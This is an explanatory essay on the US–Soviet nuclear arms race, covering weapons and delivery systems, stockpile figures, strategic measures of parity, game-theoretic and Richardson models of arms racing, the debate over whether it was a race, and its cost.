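# The Cold War nuclear arms race: how the search for parity built up a risk of extinction, and what it suggests about other technology races

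## Nuclear weapons, arsenals and the main terms

The nuclear arms race was the competition in nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union from the end of the Second World War in 1945 to the Soviet collapse in 1991. At its height, in 1986, the world held about 70,000 nuclear warheads, all but about a thousand of them American or Soviet. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that nine countries have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945. The United States built about 66,500 of them, and the Soviet Union and later Russia built about 55,000. The other seven countries built about 3 percent.

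### From kilotons to megatons

A fission weapon, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split nucleus releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most neutrons escape through the surface and the process dies out. Above a certain amount of metal, called the critical mass, the process grows into a chain reaction and the lump explodes. The designer must bring a critical mass together fast enough. Memorial University's *Hiroshima & Nagasaki explosions, August 1945* describes the two methods used that year. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, like a gun, while the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium inward.

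Engineers express a weapon's yield as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions). A Los Alamos report, *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, puts the Nagasaki explosion at 21 kilotons, based on data from other tests. No such data exist for Hiroshima, so its yield must be estimated from the heat and blast damage in the city, which indicates about 15 kilotons. Pressure gauges dropped by parachute give 16 to 17 kilotons. The comparisons below use the 15-kiloton figure.

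A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light hydrogen nuclei. A fission bomb is limited in size because its parts must stay below critical mass until it is fired. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers can add more of it to get a bigger explosion. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, nearly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was hardly a usable weapon, since it weighed 82 tons, according to Time magazine, and ran on liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Sixteen months later the United States tested a much lighter design with dry fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts that the bomb's designers expected five or six megatons but got 15, a thousand times the Hiroshima yield, and that the test caused severe radioactive contamination. The Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear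 explosion, at 50 megatons, in October 1961.

Most weapons in service were smaller than these, but yields ranged from tons to megatons. The smallest was the Davy Crockett, a battlefield launcher that could sit on a jeep and fired a warhead equivalent to 20 tons of TNT up to four kilometres. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists a 9-megaton warhead on the American Titan II missile and one of 18 to 25 megatons on a version of the Soviet SS-9. Weapons built to strike the other country's homeland are called strategic. The rest, called tactical or non-strategic, included artillery shells, land mines, torpedoes and depth charges.

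### From hours to minutes

In 1945 the only aircraft that could deliver a nuclear weapon was the B-29, a propeller-driven bomber that carried one bomb. Jet bombers followed, including the B-52, which entered service in 1955 and could fly from the United States to the Soviet Union with several bombs. The flight still took hours, during which radar could detect the bombers and their commanders could recall them.

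A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, after which the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, travels between the United States and the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it. The United States put its first ICBM, an Atlas, on alert on 31 October 1959. The Minuteman, which burned solid fuel and could leave its silo within minutes of an order, followed on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Missiles launched from submarines near the enemy's coast could reach their targets in ten or fifteen minutes.

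The first Minuteman III missiles went on alert in August 1970. Each could carry up to three 170-kiloton warheads and send each one to a different target. Warheads of this kind are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The later American MX missile carried up to ten warheads.

### What the strategists' terms mean

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat does little to deter an attack that could destroy the forces needed to retaliate. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy enough of the enemy's nuclear force to prevent or weaken retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate.

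Suppose two countries each keep 100 bombers, ten to an airfield, with one bomb per aircraft. Either could send 20 of them, two against each of the other's ten airfields. If they arrived by surprise and got through, the attacker would have 80 bombers left and the victim none. This is dangerous even if neither government wants a war, because in a crisis each knows that the other could strike first and that the side that waits could lose all its bombers. If the bombs were instead on submarines that the enemy could not find, a surprise attack would leave them intact for retaliation, which removes the reason to strike first.

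Bombers were vulnerable on their airfields, so until the early 1990s the American air force kept about a third of its strategic bombers on 15-minute alert, as Norris describes, with crews waiting in ready-rooms so that they could take off before the base was destroyed. Norris and Cochran estimate that these aircraft carried an average of about 22 weapons each, for the same reason. The American navy kept 60 to 65 percent of its missile submarines at sea. The Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert and had only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any time, but it could fire more than 80 percent of its ICBMs within minutes.

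A missile in a concrete silo is much harder to destroy than a parked bomber, but MIRVs weakened that protection. If destroying one silo takes two warheads, an attacker with single-warhead missiles must use two missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile can destroy five.

Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons and military bases rather than its cities and industry. A first strike against nuclear forces is counterforce, but planners may also want counterforce weapons for retaliation, to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired. Assured destruction is the ability to destroy a set share of the enemy's people and industry even after absorbing a first strike, and it is mutual when both sides have it. The two aims place very different demands on the size of an arsenal, because a country has a limited number of large cities, while the list of counterforce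 targets grows with every silo the other side builds.

Parity is rough equality between two nuclear forces. Whether it exists depends on what one counts: launchers, warheads, yield or throw-weight (the mass of warheads and related equipment that a missile can deliver).

### The race in outline

- 1945: The United States tests an atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
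- 1952: The United States sets off the first full-scale thermonuclear explosion.
- 1955: The Soviet Union tests a two-stage hydrogen bomb.
- 1957: The Soviet Union flies the first ICBM and uses a rocket of the same family to put the Sputnik satellite into orbit.
- 1960: The first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles goes on patrol.
- 1962: The Soviet Union stations missiles in Cuba, and the two countries come close to war before it withdraws them.
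- 1970: The United States puts the first MIRVed missiles on alert.
- 1972: The two governments sign an interim agreement that freezes their numbers of missile launchers, together with a treaty that limits anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, meant to shoot down incoming warheads.
- 1987: They agree to eliminate all their land-based missiles of intermediate range.
- 1991: They sign the START treaty, which reduces strategic forces, and five months later the Soviet Union dissolves.

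After the Soviet Union broke up, its warheads were on the territory of four new states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all agreed to return theirs to Russia, with Ukraine the last to agree, in 1994 (McNiesh, 2013, *The History of Global Nuclear Stockpiles*).

### How many warheads

The American figures below, up to 2000, are official. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists every year from 1962 to 2023, and the department released the figures for earlier years in 1993. No comparable Soviet or Russian list exists, so the Soviet and Russian figures up to 2000 are estimates by Norris and Kristensen. CNDP India, a disarmament coalition, reproduces their table as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Both entries for 2026 are estimates from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page they keep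 up to date.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000, with retired warheads |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000, with retired warheads |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 21,000, with retired warheads |
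| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 5,420, with retired warheads |

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. On these estimates, the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in 1978 and kept growing until 1986. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at 6 to 10 years. That fits the early period, when the Soviet Union reached the 1955 American total in 1961, but it is too short for the later period, because the Soviet Union did not reach the 1960 American total until about 1975.

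The evidence for the peak size of the Soviet arsenal is limited. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, gave a figure of 45,000 warheads for 1986. This was 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. Other sources give a lower peak for 1986, such as the 40,700 in a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2005). Most of the disagreement is about whether to count retired warheads, which the military has given up but technicians have not yet taken apart. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,277 of these in 1986. Subtracting them from 45,000 leaves 40,723, close to the Carnegie figure.

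World totals probably vary for the same reason. Kristensen and colleagues give a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, while The Diplomat's *Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Past and Present* (2013) gives almost 64,500. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) has a similar mismatch, because it leaves retired warheads out of each country's figure but includes them in the global total.

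Warhead counts are also a poor measure of explosive power. According to official figures reproduced by Norris and Cochran, the total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at 20,491 megatons, about 1.4 million times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1967, when the number of warheads peaked, the total yield had fallen to 12,786 megatons because lighter warheads were replacing the huge bombs of the 1950s.

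At the start of 2026 nine countries held about 12,187 nuclear warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were retired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States own almost 86 percent of the total. These figures are all estimates, and they have become harder to make because Washington has published nothing on its stockpile since the figure for September 2023, and Russian and American declarations under the New START treaty ended for good when it expired in February 2026. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) equates the usable warheads with more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, which is about a tenth of the yield of the American arsenal in 1960.

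Three questions follow from these numbers. First, why did both governments keep building weapons long after each could destroy the other's cities? Second, how dangerous was the result? Could the worst plausible outcome have been hundreds of millions or billions of deaths, or could it have been human extinction through nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot from burning cities? Third, could they have slowed the race, by treaty or by holding back on their own?

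## Theories of why rivals keep arming

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) quantified what deterrence required in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, saying that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and the total stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads.

Scholars and officials have given three explanations for why the two governments built so far beyond that number. One is that each feared the other. Another is that each hoped to gain from being ahead. The third is that the cause lay inside each country, in its armed services, weapons laboratories, arms industry and elections.

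### Fear of the other side

McNamara said that planners had to assume the worst plausible case. He did not believe that Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability, but he could not be certain, and he thought the question was in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate either way. A Soviet planner who reasoned the same way would build forces to counter America's, regardless of what Washington intended.

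McNamara argued that a nuclear build-up by either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, necessarily sets off a reaction by the other (passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and gave missile defence as an example. If the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, he said, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

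McNamara had once planned this way himself. Arms Control Wonk recounts that in December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to buy twice the strategic forces that any reasonable person would think necessary. Soviet leaders would have found it hard to tell insurance on that scale from preparation for a first strike.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the security dilemma its best-known general form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to become safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's imports could also cut off another country's trade. No world government enforces promises between states, and a government that trusts its rival today cannot know who will rule there in ten years. Two states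 that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up in an arms race.

Leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse. They know that their own weapons are defensive, assume that the rival knows it too, and so take the rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake, as British governments did in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances that they could satisfy.

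In 1975, Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, based a policy proposal on the fear explanation. He compared the two powers to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other. He wanted the United States to first suspend many of its new weapons programmes, then take further steps if Moscow responded by freezing its own build-up. His grandson, Paul S. Warnke, describes the proposal in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019).

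### Two games

Whether such a plan could work depends on what each government wants most. Suppose countries A and B must each choose to hold back or to arm, without seeing the other's choice. Each country scores the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score listed first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country most prefers to be armed while the other is not.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
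|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back and 4 by arming. If B arms, A scores 1 by holding back and 2 by arming. A does better by arming in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both arm and score 2, although they would both have scored 3 if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because even if B convinces A that it will hold back, A still scores more by arming.

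The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. In the game as applied to an arms race, each country prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (4 against 3). If B arms, A does better by arming (2 against 1). So A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. If the scores are treated as amounts, holding back gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and arming gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half, so inspections or visible restraint by B can change A's decision by raising p. In the prisoner's dilemma,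 the same calculation gives 1 + 2p for holding back and 2 + 2p for arming, so arming is better by one point whatever the value of p.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and the stag hunt shows why. Suppose A's score for holding back while B arms is a catastrophic −7 instead of 1. A would then hold back only if it was more than 90 percent sure that B would too. A country that could lose its whole nuclear force in one attack is in that position, while a country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate if it misjudged its rival. For this reason, some American analysts around 1960 thought that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos.

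Real rivals decide every year whether to arm, which improves the prospects for restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. A country that breaks a bargain gains one point in the first year, but loses one point in every later year once the other side arms too. Restraint can therefore be the better choice if each side can detect cheating and respond to it. Two governments that both want superiority can still make a treaty, though it depends more on inspection than on goodwill.

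*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation. One gap is that they assume each player knows the other's preferences, and McNamara did not know Moscow's.

### Richardson's equations

The games offer a choice between arming and not arming, whereas governments also decide how much to arm. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations for this. If x and y are the arms of the two countries, the rates at which they change are:

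dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that k is the strength of the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The constant a is "fatigue", the drag that the first country's existing arms place on further arming, and g is a fixed grievance. The corresponding constants for the second country are l, b and h.

Suppose that the two countries are identical and start level. Then x equals y, and the two equations reduce to one: dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. Arming stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at x = g/(a − k). With a = 2 and g = 10, the results are:

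| Reaction to the rival (k) | Level at which arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 100 |
| 2 or more | none: growth without limit |

At k = 2, reaction cancels fatigue, and both countries add 10 units a year forever. Above 2, the growth speeds up. If the countries differ, their arms settle only when the product of their fatigue rates, ab, is greater than the product of their reaction rates, kl. Near the threshold, a slightly weaker reaction greatly lowers the final level, even if neither country gives up its grievance.

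Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They leave out budget limits, strategy, new kinds of weapon and the decision to go to war. They also leave open whether arms are measured in money, missiles or warheads. Smith considers this vagueness both a strength and a weakness, since it lets researchers apply the model almost anywhere but makes it hard to refute. Statistical tests have given the model only limited support.

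A more serious difficulty in explaining the Cold War is that domestic causes can produce the same curve. With k = 2.5 and a = 2, the symmetric equation becomes dx/dt = 0.5x + 10. If a country instead ignores its rival, k = 0, but its arms industry may use each order to win a bigger one. Existing arms then lead to more arms, so a is negative, say −0.5. The equation is again dx/dt = 0.5x + 10, so arms totals alone cannot show whether a country is responding to its rival or to its own arms industry.

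### Counterforce and multiple warheads

How strongly a nuclear power must react to a rival's buildup depends on what it plans to hit. If it wants only assured destruction, extra enemy missiles matter only if they endanger the weapons it would retaliate with. Missiles on submarines pose little threat to the other side's submarines, because hunting submarines takes other equipment. Jervis concluded that if both sides relied on submarines, each could build as many missiles as it liked and the other would have no military need to respond. In Richardson's model, k, which measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, would then be close to zero.

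Counterforce aims have the opposite effect. McNamara (1962), in his *"No Cities" Speech*, said that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the American goal should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population. A planner with that goal must base the size of the arsenal on the number of enemy silos. Suppose that destroying a silo takes two warheads, and that each missile carries one warhead and has its own silo. If side A has 1,000 missiles, side B needs 2,000. A then needs 4,000 to destroy B's silos, so B needs 8,000. The requirement has no ceiling, because each missile one side adds gives the other side another silo to destroy.

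With MIRVs, the attack takes far fewer missiles. Destroying 1,000 silos takes 2,000 single-warhead missiles, but only 667 missiles with three warheads each, like the Minuteman III, or 200 with ten. The table shows what happens if both sides have 1,000 missiles in silos and one side strikes first.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Missiles the attacker has left | Missiles the victim has left |
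|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |

An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up its own missiles and still leaves the victim with half its force. When each missile carries ten warheads, the side that waits could lose everything, as with the bombers on their airfields.

Real weapons would have destroyed fewer silos. If each warhead had an independent 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, 9 percent of the silos would survive two shots, leaving the victim 90 missiles with 900 warheads. The victim would also still have its submarines, and American submarines carried 656 missiles in 1967. MIRVs made striking first look better than waiting, but the attacker would still have risked retaliation.

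### Pursuit of advantage

If fear alone drove the race, nuclear weapons should have made it easy to stop. Jervis himself pointed out that security had become cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and either side could offset the other's spending on a first strike by spending much less to protect its own forces. In this view, which scholars call the theory of the nuclear revolution, competition was pointless once both sides had large nuclear forces. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* describes how the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green starts from the theory's main difficulty, which is explaining why the two sides kept competing between 1969 and 1979.

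Green argues that competition can benefit a country even if nobody ever escapes the stalemate. In passages quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Revolution That Failed*, he says that superiority, or the appearance of it, strengthens deterrence, makes the enemy divert resources and helps hold alliances together. A government can want these benefits without believing it could win a nuclear war.

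Writing for the University of Virginia's Statecraft Lab, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that even a country with a survivable arsenal worries that new weapons will neutralise it, and may be tempted to build war-winning forces of its own. It may also need more than a survivable arsenal if it relies on nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack. Elsewhere, Lieber and Press accept that the nuclear stalemate was real in the later decades of the Cold War. The rivals may still have kept building in the hope of escaping it, even if that hope was mistaken.

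The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, Warnke's opponent in the 1970s, thought only one side was pursuing an advantage. He argued that the Soviet Union was surging ahead while American strategic programmes declined, and that two countries moving in different directions were not racing. On this view, American restraint would give the Soviet Union the lead. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter, similarly complained that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and "when we slow down". Wohlstetter did not oppose all arms control, however. A reply published by the Arms Control Association quotes him as favouring reductions to equal, lower totals.

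Fear and ambition can also coexist in one government. In its introduction to documents from the middle of the Cold War, the National Security Archive (2021) concludes that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and both sought an advantage.

### Domestic engines

In his 1967 speech, McNamara also gave an explanation other than action and reaction, which he called the "mad momentum" of nuclear weaponry. When a weapon works, he said, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than prudence requires. He argued at length in the same speech that missile defences fuel the race, then announced a limited one, officially against China. To explain this decision, Arms Control Wonk points to a study of bureaucratic and domestic politics in the Johnson administration.

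Lieutenant General James Gavin, who retired as the Pentagon's chief of research and development in 1958, had already described fierce pressures from arms manufacturers, according to The New York Review of Books. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further. According to Smith, he thought the histories of individual weapons systems made action-reaction a highly dubious explanation, and he saw national armaments policy as driven from within.

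In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) notes that a government may also arm for domestic reasons, such as helping industry or reducing unemployment, and that the growth of the American navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently had nothing to do with any rival. He also observes that politicians and officials tend to believe the intelligence estimates that support what they already want. In 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. A country that seems to be reacting to its enemy may therefore be reacting to an estimate that someone at home had an interest in raising.

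### Quantity and quality

Huntington is better known for distinguishing races in quantity, in which states add more of the weapons they have, from races in quality, in which they replace existing weapons with new types. He thought races in quantity were more dangerous because the richer or more determined side eventually pulls ahead, and the other may decide to fight before it is too late. Such a race also takes a growing share of money and men from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice.

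A new type of weapon, by contrast, can erase much of the leader's advantage. In 1908 Britain led Germany by 63 to 26 in older battleships, but by only 12 to 9 in the Dreadnoughts that were making them obsolete. A race in quality also need not raise spending, since new weapons can replace old ones in the budget. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, the period in which the Dreadnought arrived.

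The nuclear race had both features, and MIRVs expose a weakness in Huntington's argument. They were a qualitative advance that both sides could acquire, yet they increased the reward for striking first. Equal forces give little protection when each can destroy the other. The Federation of American Scientists added another danger when it reprinted the essay in 1987, which was that very short warning times could bring on a war nobody wanted.

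### What each explanation predicts

| | Fear | Advantage | Domestic engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a country builds fastest | After its rival builds, or seems about to | When it sees a chance to get ahead | When budgets, elections or a finished design favour it |
| What it builds | Weapons that can survive an attack | Accurate missiles, missile defences, forces for hunting submarines | Something for each armed service, even if the weapons overlap |
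| What officials discuss in private | The danger of a first strike | Political leverage, or winning a war | Budgets, contracts and votes |
| How it responds to a rival's restraint | It slows down | It tries to take or extend the lead | It changes little |

Some evidence fits more than one theory. A country that is far behind will build quickly whether it is frightened or ambitious, so what it does after catching up is more revealing. A frightened government has less reason to keep building once its forces could survive an attack, while an ambitious one has as much reason as before. Private records also deserve more weight than public speeches, because officials can cite fear whatever their reason for wanting a weapon.

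## Stockpile and spending figures, and what parity meant

Judging what each government did after the Soviet Union caught up requires a date for parity, which depends on what is counted. According to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs in 1970 and in submarine missile launchers in 1974–75. It moved ahead in total warheads in 1978, but at the start of 1979 it still had little more than half as many strategic warheads as the United States.

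### Who was ahead in the late 1970s

The launcher and warhead counts below are for 1 January 1979 and come from the Department of Defense's annual report for fiscal year 1981. The last row applies percentages from the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) to the ICBM totals. The CIA made the other comparisons in 1976.

| What one counts | Who led | Size or history of the lead |
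|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and long-range bombers | Soviet Union | 2,504 to 2,058 |
| Strategic warheads | United States | 9,200 to 5,000 |
| Total yield, as equivalent megatonnage | Soviet Union | Ahead since the early 1970s |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union | Far ahead since the late 1960s |
| Missile throw-weight plus bomber payload | Neither | Roughly level since the early 1970s |
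| Ability to destroy silos (K factor) | United States | Lead grew in the early 1970s |
| ICBMs left after the other side's first strike | Soviet Union | About 560–840 to 420–630 |

Equivalent megatonnage accounts for how much of its energy a big explosion wastes on ground close to the target. The CIA took the square root of yields above one megaton and raised smaller yields to the power of two-thirds. A 9-megaton Titan II warhead counts as 3. The three 170-kiloton warheads on a Minuteman III total about half a megaton but count as 0.92. The Titan II therefore has almost 18 times the yield of the Minuteman III but only about three times the equivalent megatonnage.

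The K factor measures the threat to a hardened target such as a silo. It is the yield raised to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. Halving the CEP quadruples K, while the same gain from yield alone would require a warhead eight times as powerful. This is why the United States could lead in K with lighter warheads.

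Throw-weight mattered mainly for the future, because a bigger missile can carry more warheads once engineers make them small enough. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who opposed the SALT II treaty, put the Soviet advantage in ICBM throw-weight at 3.5 to 1. As the table shows, the gap vanished when bomber payloads were included, and the United States had many more bombers.

Both arsenals were enormous by any of these measures. The CIA calculated that each side could hit more than 29,000 square nautical miles (about 100,000 square kilometres) with blast strong enough to destroy reinforced buildings. That figure is too high because it ignores overlap between explosions, but cities cover only a small part of either country.

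### What would be left after a first strike

Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, argued in 1976 that the important comparison was between the forces each side would have left after an attack. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) defines this "residual potential" as the combined throw-weight of the launchers remaining after an initial nuclear strike. American intelligence adopted measures of this kind around 1976–77.

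The result depends heavily on who shoots first. The United States had about 2,150 warheads on its ICBMs but needed 2,796 to aim two at each of the 1,398 Soviet ICBMs. The Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs and needed 2,108 to aim two at each of the 1,054 American ones. An American official could therefore correctly say that the Soviet Union could target every American silo twice and the United States could not do the same.

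A Soviet official could assess the same forces differently. At least 60 percent of Soviet strategic warheads were on ICBMs, whose locations the Americans knew, compared with about 23 percent of American warheads. A first strike therefore put a far larger share of the Soviet force at risk than of the American force. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) identifies this imbalance as the reason either side could look like the vulnerable one.

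The estimates were also uncertain. In 1978 American intelligence estimated that about 650 Soviet silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike. Podvig, using Soviet archives, puts the number available for retaliation in 1979 at about 300. The Congressional Budget Office warned that nobody could be sure how reliable or accurate missiles would be in a mass attack, or how many later warheads the first explosions would destroy.

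As Leitenberg sets it out, Nitze argued that a Soviet strike on American ICBMs would succeed using only a small part of the Soviet force. An American president would then hold back from retaliating, because the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. He concluded that Moscow could use the threat of such a strike for blackmail without firing anything. Paul Warnke, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that the attack would probably fail, and that no Soviet leader could count on an American president doing nothing.

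The critics had the stronger argument. Half of American strategic warheads were on submarines and half of the equivalent megatonnage was on bombers, so the United States could have devastated the Soviet Union without a single ICBM. Comparing only the surviving land-based missiles left out most of the American deterrent. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* does not compare the two forces or measure what each would have left.

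### How both sides could be behind

Officials who wanted more weapons could choose the measure that supported their case. The Harvard professor Paul Doty observed in Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* that American hawks cited throw-weight while doves cited warheads. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger sided with the hawks. According to the Department of Defense's official history, he dismissed the navy's 656 submarine missiles as essentially useless against Soviet silos and wanted arms talks to correct the American disadvantage in throw-weight.

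Moscow could point to its own deficits in warheads, accuracy and bombers, and to a larger number of enemies. The CIA thought that the combined threat from the United States, its allies and China influenced Soviet planning, and a force equal to America's alone would not match that threat. An American intelligence assessment published by the State Department noted that Soviet efforts had not slackened after the Soviet Union reached parity, but also that Soviet leaders worried about falling behind in quality.

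By the end of the decade the Pentagon's stated aim was "essential equivalence", which meant having forces at least equal overall to the Soviet Union's and recognised as such by other countries. The case for matching Soviet forces therefore rested partly on how other governments saw the balance. American advantages had to offset Soviet ones, and Moscow could not be allowed a monopoly on any major capability. In the same annual report, the Pentagon conceded that people who had studied the matter closely had known for more than 20 years that nuclear superiority could not be turned into a winning strategy without unacceptable consequences.

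It is hard to infer motives from the build-up. *The Nitze Scenario* quotes Nitze acknowledging that one could interpret the Soviet course as either an attempt to catch up and stop or a bid for superiority. A government that demands equality on every measure with a rival that has a different mix of weapons will end up ahead on some measures, and the rival may see this as a bid for superiority.

### Was it a race at all?

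In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter used figures for American budgets and weapons to argue that the United States and the Soviet Union were not racing.

In 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961. From 1961 it fell by an average of about 8 percent a year, to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total yield of strategic weapons in 1972 was about the same as in 1955 and two-fifths of its peak. Equivalent megatonnage had nearly halved. Even the number of strategic warheads, if those on air-defence missiles are counted, had peaked in 1964 at about 30 percent above the 1972 level.

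Wohlstetter argued that so few people had noticed because the public debates new weapons and ignores retirements. Between 1956 and the early 1970s the air force gave up nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers and their reconnaissance versions, the Atlas and Titan I missiles, and most of its air defences. Meanwhile Soviet strategic spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. He also disputed the claim that the military builds whatever it can, listing projects that the Pentagon had cancelled after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft.

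The main reply to Wohlstetter draws on his own figures. The number of offensive strategic warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, while their average yield fell to less than a quarter. Smaller warheads could still threaten Soviet missiles if they were more accurate. By the K formula, a warhead with an eighth of the yield and half the CEP is just as dangerous to a silo. The fall in megatonnage reduced the potential for fallout and wide-area damage, as he said, but a Soviet planner worried about a first strike would have watched accuracy and warhead numbers. Both were rising, and by 1979 the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads, up from about 4,200 ten years earlier.

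The budget comparison also starts from an exceptional period, when the United States was paying for a huge bomber fleet, continental air defences and its first missiles at the same time. Spending could fall after that even if the country was just as interested in competing. Still, Wohlstetter seriously weakened the action-reaction account of spending, because American strategic budgets fell for more than a decade while Soviet ones rose. A leader relying on heavy earlier investment and a follower catching up would produce that pattern.

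### What it cost

*Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings study by Stephen Schwartz and colleagues, put the cost of the American nuclear programme from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Only about 7 percent of that was spent on building the warheads. More than half went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them, and much of the rest on command systems and defences.

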